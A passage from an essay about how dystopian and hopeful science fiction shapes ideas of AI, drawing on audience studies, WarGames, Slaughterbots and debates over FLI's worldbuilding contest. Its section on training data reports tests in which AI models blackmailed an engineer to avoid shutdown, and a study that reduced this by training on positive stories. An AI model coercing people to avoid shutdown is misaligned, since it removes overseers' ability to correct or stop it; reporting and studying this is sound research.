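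Nanotechnology had the strongest links with science fiction and worried people least, while GM crops had the weakest links and worried people most, mainly because of what they had seen in the news. The study covered only three technologies, none of them AI, so it can't establish a general rule. But in the discussions of nanotechnology, the frightening story had not crowded out the hopeful ones. People knew the story in which tiny robots reduce the world to "grey goo", and often laughed at it. They also remembered hopeful stories, such as one about a shrunken submarine travelling through a patient's body, and often took those more seriously. Hughes and Kitzinger found one group with strong reservations about nanotechnology, made up of Muslim women who feared that the state would use it to watch them. These women also mentioned science fiction, but connected it with the suspicion they had faced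 since the attacks of September 2001.

Vicsek and Pinter accept that audiences can tell films from forecasts, as Jenny Kitzinger argued again in 2010. They reply that this only tells us about what people expect. Someone may laugh at a killer robot in a film and still have no picture of a better future with AI.

An experiment in Germany comes closer to testing what people can picture. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he is building a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of what robots could do for elderly people, and said whether they would use one.

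The robot film made the students' ideas clearer by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. The film had no detectable effect on their willingness to use a robot. The estimate was a rise of 0.16 points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds. Appel and colleagues also found that students with clearer ideas tended to feel that robots fitted their values, and that those students were more willing to use one. The film may therefore have raised willingness indirectly, but this is less certain than the first result because the researchers assigned the films at random but not the students' values.

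So a friendly film can give people a clearer picture of a technology without making them favour it. This gives some support to the idea that hopeful stories supply something people lack, although a leaflet about care robots might have worked as well. It doesn't show that dystopian films make good futures harder to imagine, because neither group watched one. To test that, researchers could show some people a dystopian film about AI and others an unrelated film, then ask everyone to describe a good future with AI. Vaguer descriptions from the first group would be evidence that dystopian films crowd out positive visions.

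### Stories in the training data of AI models

A newer and separate worry is that AI models may learn to behave like fictional villains because their training text includes science fiction. In tests with an invented scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the safety training of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had not covered such situations, so Claude fell back on expectations about AI that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. They then trained a model on invented stories about AIs behaving well, along with documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on both stories and documents reduced bad behaviour in the tests by a factor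 of between 1.3 and 3 compared with training on the documents alone. This is good evidence that hopeful stories can improve a model's behaviour, even if no person reads them. The evidence that dystopian stories caused the blackmail is weaker, because Kutasov and colleagues did not compare Claude with a model trained without science fiction.

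## Why do critics defend cautionary stories and distrust hopeful ones written to order?

Even if hopeful visions of AI are scarce, a society might still make good decisions by focusing on what it wants to avoid. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted governments to fight the worst evils of the day instead of trying to build an ideal society, partly because people can agree that a kind of suffering is bad more easily than they can agree on the perfect way to live. By this reasoning, a country could outlaw a dangerous use of AI without first agreeing on what AI is for.

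Aguirre's comparison with parents contains a reply, since a parent who thinks only about dangers misses opportunities. Avoiding harm also doesn't help a government choose between safe options, such as paying for AI tutors or better weather forecasts. But governments make such choices in every budget and rarely consult a picture of life in 2045. A shared vision seems more useful for work that takes decades and needs rival countries to cooperate, such as a treaty on AGI.

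### Should forecasts of doom count for more?

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, went further than Popper. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed that people making decisions about powerful technology should give forecasts of doom more weight than forecasts of bliss when the two conflict.

He argued that evolution works in small steps, so most of its mistakes are small, while technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct them. A technology also gathers momentum once people depend on it, so people are freest to choose early on. His main reason was that people have a right to risk their own property or even their own lives, but not the existence of humanity, because future people can't agree to the bet. He thought a chance of paradise didn't justify the risk, since humanity can do without paradise.

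Jonas also thought that people learn what they value through fear, when they imagine losing it. He saw this as a serious use for science fiction and gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. Huxley's citizens are healthy, comfortable and drugged, and a reader who recoils from their lives learns something about what a good life needs. If Jonas is right, a dystopian story can help supply the picture of a good future that FLI wanted.

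FLI's staff had complained that vivid disasters make people react to the possibility of harm and ignore its probability. Jonas thought people *should* react to the possibility when the harm would be the end of humanity. The complaint is more convincing for lesser harms, where a society can make a mistake and recover.

The rule of giving more weight to forecasts of doom doesn't settle which forecast to believe when both sides predict doom. For example, one expert might expect advanced AI to kill everyone, while another expects a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop. Hopeful stories are also still useful under the rule, because someone can give warnings more weight and still want to know what they would give up by heeding them.

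Pictures of the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped ideas about nuclear power from the start, and accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima kept people afraid of it. In 2018 the Royal Society team drew on a workshop with people who had been close to earlier arguments about technology. Some participants thought the fear of nuclear power had partly helped, because it led people in the industry to build a concern for safety into their working culture.

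The hopeful story about nuclear power did some damage. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power did progress, but more slowly than such promises had led people to expect, and this affected later decisions about policy and investment. Critics were still quoting Strauss decades later.

Some workshop participants recalled this, but they had no way to compare the industry with one that nobody feared. The fear was also based on the real destruction of two cities, so it is weak evidence of what invented disasters can do. And it may have done harm. Where public opposition stopped reactors, power companies often burned coal or gas instead, and the air pollution from those fuels kills people without creating a memorable image.

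### *WarGames* and the president

*WarGames*, a film released in June 1983, is a better example of fiction working as a warning. A teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer can't tell the game from reality and nearly launches the American missiles.

Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984,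 after more than a year of work by officials, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, the first national policy on the security of government computers.

Specialists already knew of the danger. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had described it in a 1967 paper, and the film's writers had consulted him. The film brought an existing warning to a man who could order people to act, but it didn't discover the risk or supply the remedy. It raised a question that his staff could answer in a week, whereas few of the fears in films about AI are so easy to check.

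The response also addressed only half the plot. At the start of *WarGames*, the military gives a computer control of its missiles because too many officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a test. NSDD-145 was about keeping intruders out and did not address giving a machine that much authority. The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting civilian government computers, but some members of Congress objected to a spy agency having that power, and a 1987 law gave much of the job to a civilian body.

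*WarGames* is one film, and people remember it because it worked. Nobody has counted the cautionary films that changed nothing. *WarGames* also takes place in the present and ends with the war averted, so it isn't dystopian. It is good evidence that cautionary fiction can be useful, but not that the fiction has to show a ruined world.

### Warnings from people who like technology

In a 2014 *WIRED* essay, Michael Solana told writers to stop producing dystopias because they were making everyone afraid of technology. *WIRED* also published an opposing essay titled "Actually, society needs dystopian sci-fi more than ever".

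Some writers who tell frightening stories about technology are enthusiasts for it themselves. Daniel H. Wilson has a doctorate in robotics and wrote *Robopocalypse* (2011), in which an AI turns the world's machines against people, but some robots gain their freedom and fight on the human side. Ramez Naam, who used to work at Microsoft, published a book in favour of enhancing the human body and mind before he wrote *Nexus* (2012), a thriller about a drug that links people's brains. Criminals and governments use the drug to control people, but the state's violent attempts to suppress it are just as frightening. A reader could finish either novel worried about misuse and still want the technology.

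FLI has made cautionary films too. In *Slaughterbots* (2017), produced with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a salesman shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. FLI and Russell showed the film at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. FLI released a sequel in 2021 and *Artificial Escalation*, a film about AI in nuclear command, in 2023.

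Aguirre explained part of the thinking behind FLI's campaign in a forum discussion about such weapons, archived on the Effective Altruism Forum in *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*. He wanted an international agreement and thought countries would not reach one until people saw the weapons as shameful. A horrifying film is a reasonable way to create that feeling, but by the time the sequel came out, the talks in Geneva had produced no binding treaty.

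Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, criticised *Slaughterbots* in *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build a small armed drone, but thought the film left out the defences people would develop and made it too easy for terrorists to get huge numbers of drones. He complained that the makers had chosen their assumptions to suit the ending. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues defended the film in the same magazine. FLI had commissioned it to support a policy, just as it later commissioned hopeful stories, and critics soon made Scharre's complaint about the contest too.

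### Five years after AGI

The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest required a world where AGI had existed for at least five years and the great powers were roughly the same as today's. The opening comment under the institute's post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, called this combination implausible. The commenter expected AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a technological singularity, meaning change so fast and deep that nobody can usefully predict what comes after. On that view, a story that followed the rules would teach readers something false.

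Aguirre, who was partly responsible for the rules, replied that FLI had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He said FLI had changed one thing and left much of the world alone, without claiming that this was the most likely outcome. He pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting website he co-founded, where users gave about a 20% chance that the later stage of rapid change would take more than 60 months to arrive. He also said FLI hoped to run exercises with stranger assumptions later.

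A 20% chance is high enough to be worth a story. But the rules also required peace between the great powers and a bright outlook, so the chance of meeting all the requirements must be lower. Mako Yass, who later won, doubted the forecast because people who expect a singularity have little reason to care about points on a website afterwards.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more careful defence of the five years. Many people who expect a gradual transition define it as the world economy doubling over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the current rate by Shah's estimate. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and the AI at that point counts as AGI, four years of the slower doubling remain. The two-year doubling comes next, so AGI will have existed for six years before anything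 like a singularity.

This makes the timing consistent, but only for a fairly modest kind of AGI. In *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*, the commenter Czynski answered that even this slow version would upset relations between countries. Czynski also found it implausible that AI able to improve itself would need eight years for the first doubling.

### The COVID comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo, who posts as kokotajlod and later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a race to superhuman AI, worried about how authors would reach a happy ending, though he had no objection to the ending itself. Whether the future goes well depends partly on facts that nobody can change, such as how hard it is to make an AI share human goals, or whether smaller accidents give a warning first. An author who has to write a happy ending will be tempted to assume that these facts are favorable.

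He asked readers of the Future of Life Institute thread to imagine that it was January 2020 and somebody was preparing the world for COVID by collecting optimistic stories, in which few people die and the economy hardly suffers. In these stories, the virus would be less infectious and less deadly than it really was, masks and vaccines would work better than they do, and more people would obey lockdowns. Each story would contain many such small errors, and officials could not make most of them come true.

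Policies based on the stories would then fail. A government might order a lockdown strict enough to damage the economy and people's mental health but too weak to control the virus, because a lockdown of that strength had worked in the stories.

Kokotajlo wanted entrants in FLI's contest to begin with a realistic world and then describe actions that would turn it into a good one. The actions could be extremely hard to carry out, since people can still aim at something difficult. He considered it cheating to set the background facts to "easy mode", but he didn't ask FLI to cancel the contest.

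Aguirre agreed that the interesting stories were those in which things go well "due to agency rather than luck", and said FLI would consider changing the rules to stress this. Kokotajlo answered that warning the entrants mattered less than warning anyone who planned to act on their ideas. He later followed his own advice in *AI 2027* (2025). The team first wrote the ending they thought followed from their assumptions, in which AI kills nearly everyone, and then a more hopeful one that branches from roughly the same starting point.

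"To Light" shows that the distinction can be hard to apply. Yass made some of the background facts difficult, such as how suddenly an AI starts acting on its own plans. But his world survives because of a test that reveals what an AI intends. Building the test is an admirable action, but whether such a test is possible is a fact about AI that no author controls. After reaching the final, Yass also admitted that he had left out some of the grimmest risks he noticed because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in his entry.

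Jackson Wagner, who had no connection with FLI, defended the contest at length and later recommended his favourite entries in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. But he called Kokotajlo's point fair, and expected the contest to push authors towards saying that making AI safe had turned out to be surprisingly easy. When he became a finalist, he admitted to a similar fault. In his story, governments adopt prediction markets as if this were effortless and inevitable, though he considered it a long shot.

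Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were. Their authors worried about giant corporations and the climate, and some didn't seem to realise that making AI safe was difficult. So requiring a bright future hadn't made all the stories cheerful, or ensured that authors worked on the danger FLI cared about most.

### Can a pleasant future be honest?

Czynski also had a more basic objection, which better rules would not have met, drawn from "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that Benjamin Franklin might accept that life has improved since his time, but much of modern life would shock him, and a much better future should shock people today in the same way. If so, the least realistic future is one that looks normal, which is what FLI had asked for. "A positive vision which is false is a lie," Czynski wrote. Czynski thought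 lying to the public was bad, but that FLI's staff also risked lying to themselves, which was worse.

Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation. People with a safe AGI might ask it to go slowly so that they could adjust. He imagined an inventor telling such a system to give the world 15% economic growth a year for 30 years and prevent any big wars. Czynski thought it absurd to expect stable politics alongside this, and the size of the change supports that objection, since the world economy would end up about 66 times as large. Czynski added that someone else would soon build a less restrained AGI. Another commenter, Robert Kralisch, thought the first system could quietly prevent that. But then the AI would be in charge, and the "balance" between the US, the EU and China would be mostly for show.

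Wagner's argument about honesty is stronger. He argued that if a good future is bound to sound frightening, its supporters can keep quiet about it, make up something nicer, or describe it so alarmingly that the public rejects it. He found all three immoral or self-defeating. Telling America's founders that their descendants would sit in front of machines all day and eat food from factories would be accurate, but it would mislead them if they would have welcomed the progress as a whole. A fair description of a strange but good future should therefore sound mostly good.

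Czynski denied that such a description has to exist, since a future that is good for its inhabitants may be impossible to describe appealingly in today's language. The British survey of hopes and fears gives this some support, because the idea of AI as a perfect friend worried many more people than it excited.

Wagner also defended unlikely stories as plans. He wrote that an ambitious start-up's business plan reads like overly specific science fiction, and sketched one in which a company builds a private rocket, makes it nine times bigger, earns money from NASA and satellite internet, and heads for Mars. The company is recognisably SpaceX, and its example shows that a detailed vision can guide people who have the money and authority to act on it. But plenty of failed start-ups had detailed visions too. A company can also drop a bad plan after a failed launch, whereas Yass's world rests on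 the assumption that humanity would get only one try with AGI.

The objection about motives is easier to overlook. The Royal Society team's second case was genetically modified crops, whose supporters promised rice with added vitamin A for malnourished people and drought-resistant plants. Many people asked who was developing the crops and who would profit. The team saw a parallel with AI, which also involves large promises and a few powerful companies. A nonprofit like FLI has less to gain than a seed company, but readers who learn that somebody paid for a hopeful story about AI will probably ask the same questions.

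### Objections to both sides

The economist and blogger Noah Smith argues that fiction already has plenty of friendly AI characters, and that the people who build AI pay attention to the warnings. The film counts support his first point, since about half of AI characters are not villains. But a story can include a lovable robot without showing a good society. R2-D2 is brave and loyal, but *Star Wars* also contains slavery, a galactic empire and almost continuous war.

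The second point is true of at least some builders, though "paying attention" can mean many things. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI, which set out to build human-level AI. His warning came from a work of philosophy, and he responded to it by trying to build the technology well.

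The novelist Tom Gammarino suggests that warnings can have this effect because frightening stories also make the technology look thrilling. A film about a dangerous machine has to make the machine impressive, or the audience won't be afraid of it. The writer Alex Blechman joked about this in 2021, imagining a technology company that proudly announces it has built the "Torment Nexus" from a classic novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

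OpenAI came close to the joke in May 2024, when it demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could converse aloud in a warm, flirtatious voice. Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film that ends with the AI leaving the man who loves it. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in the film, then said she had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI denied copying her but withdrew the voice. If builders take the machine from a story and ignore the ending, the mood of the ending matters less than either FLI or its critics suppose. The evidence that they do this is anecdotal, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

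Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, thinks both sides misread the stories. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors* (2021), she argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not an assessment of technology. Writers give machines feelings and free will because a plot needs characters, and the result is usually a metaphor for human affairs. Treating these stories as forecasts draws attention away from what companies and governments already do with AI, such as scoring and monitoring people.

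Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", fits her account well. Its robots are manufactured workers who rise up and destroy their masters, a plot that audiences three years after the Russian Revolution could follow without any interest in engineering. The Royal Society team similarly suggested that the fear of being ruled by a cleverer machine may owe something to colonial history, because colonisers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they conquered. On this reading, AI villains stand for people, as the pigs do in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, so a tally of them measures how writers feel about power, and asking writers for nicer robots would miss the point of the stories.

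Hermann is convincing about what many writers intend, but audiences don't have to read a story as its author meant it. The students in Budapest used *The Terminator* to describe the future even though most of them thought it exaggerated. Her contrast between fictional and real dangers has weakened since 2021, because AI models have resorted to blackmail in tests. Her argument also applies less to FLI's contest than to films, because FLI asked entrants to explain how their institutions worked and how they had kept AGI under control, which a metaphor doesn't have to do.
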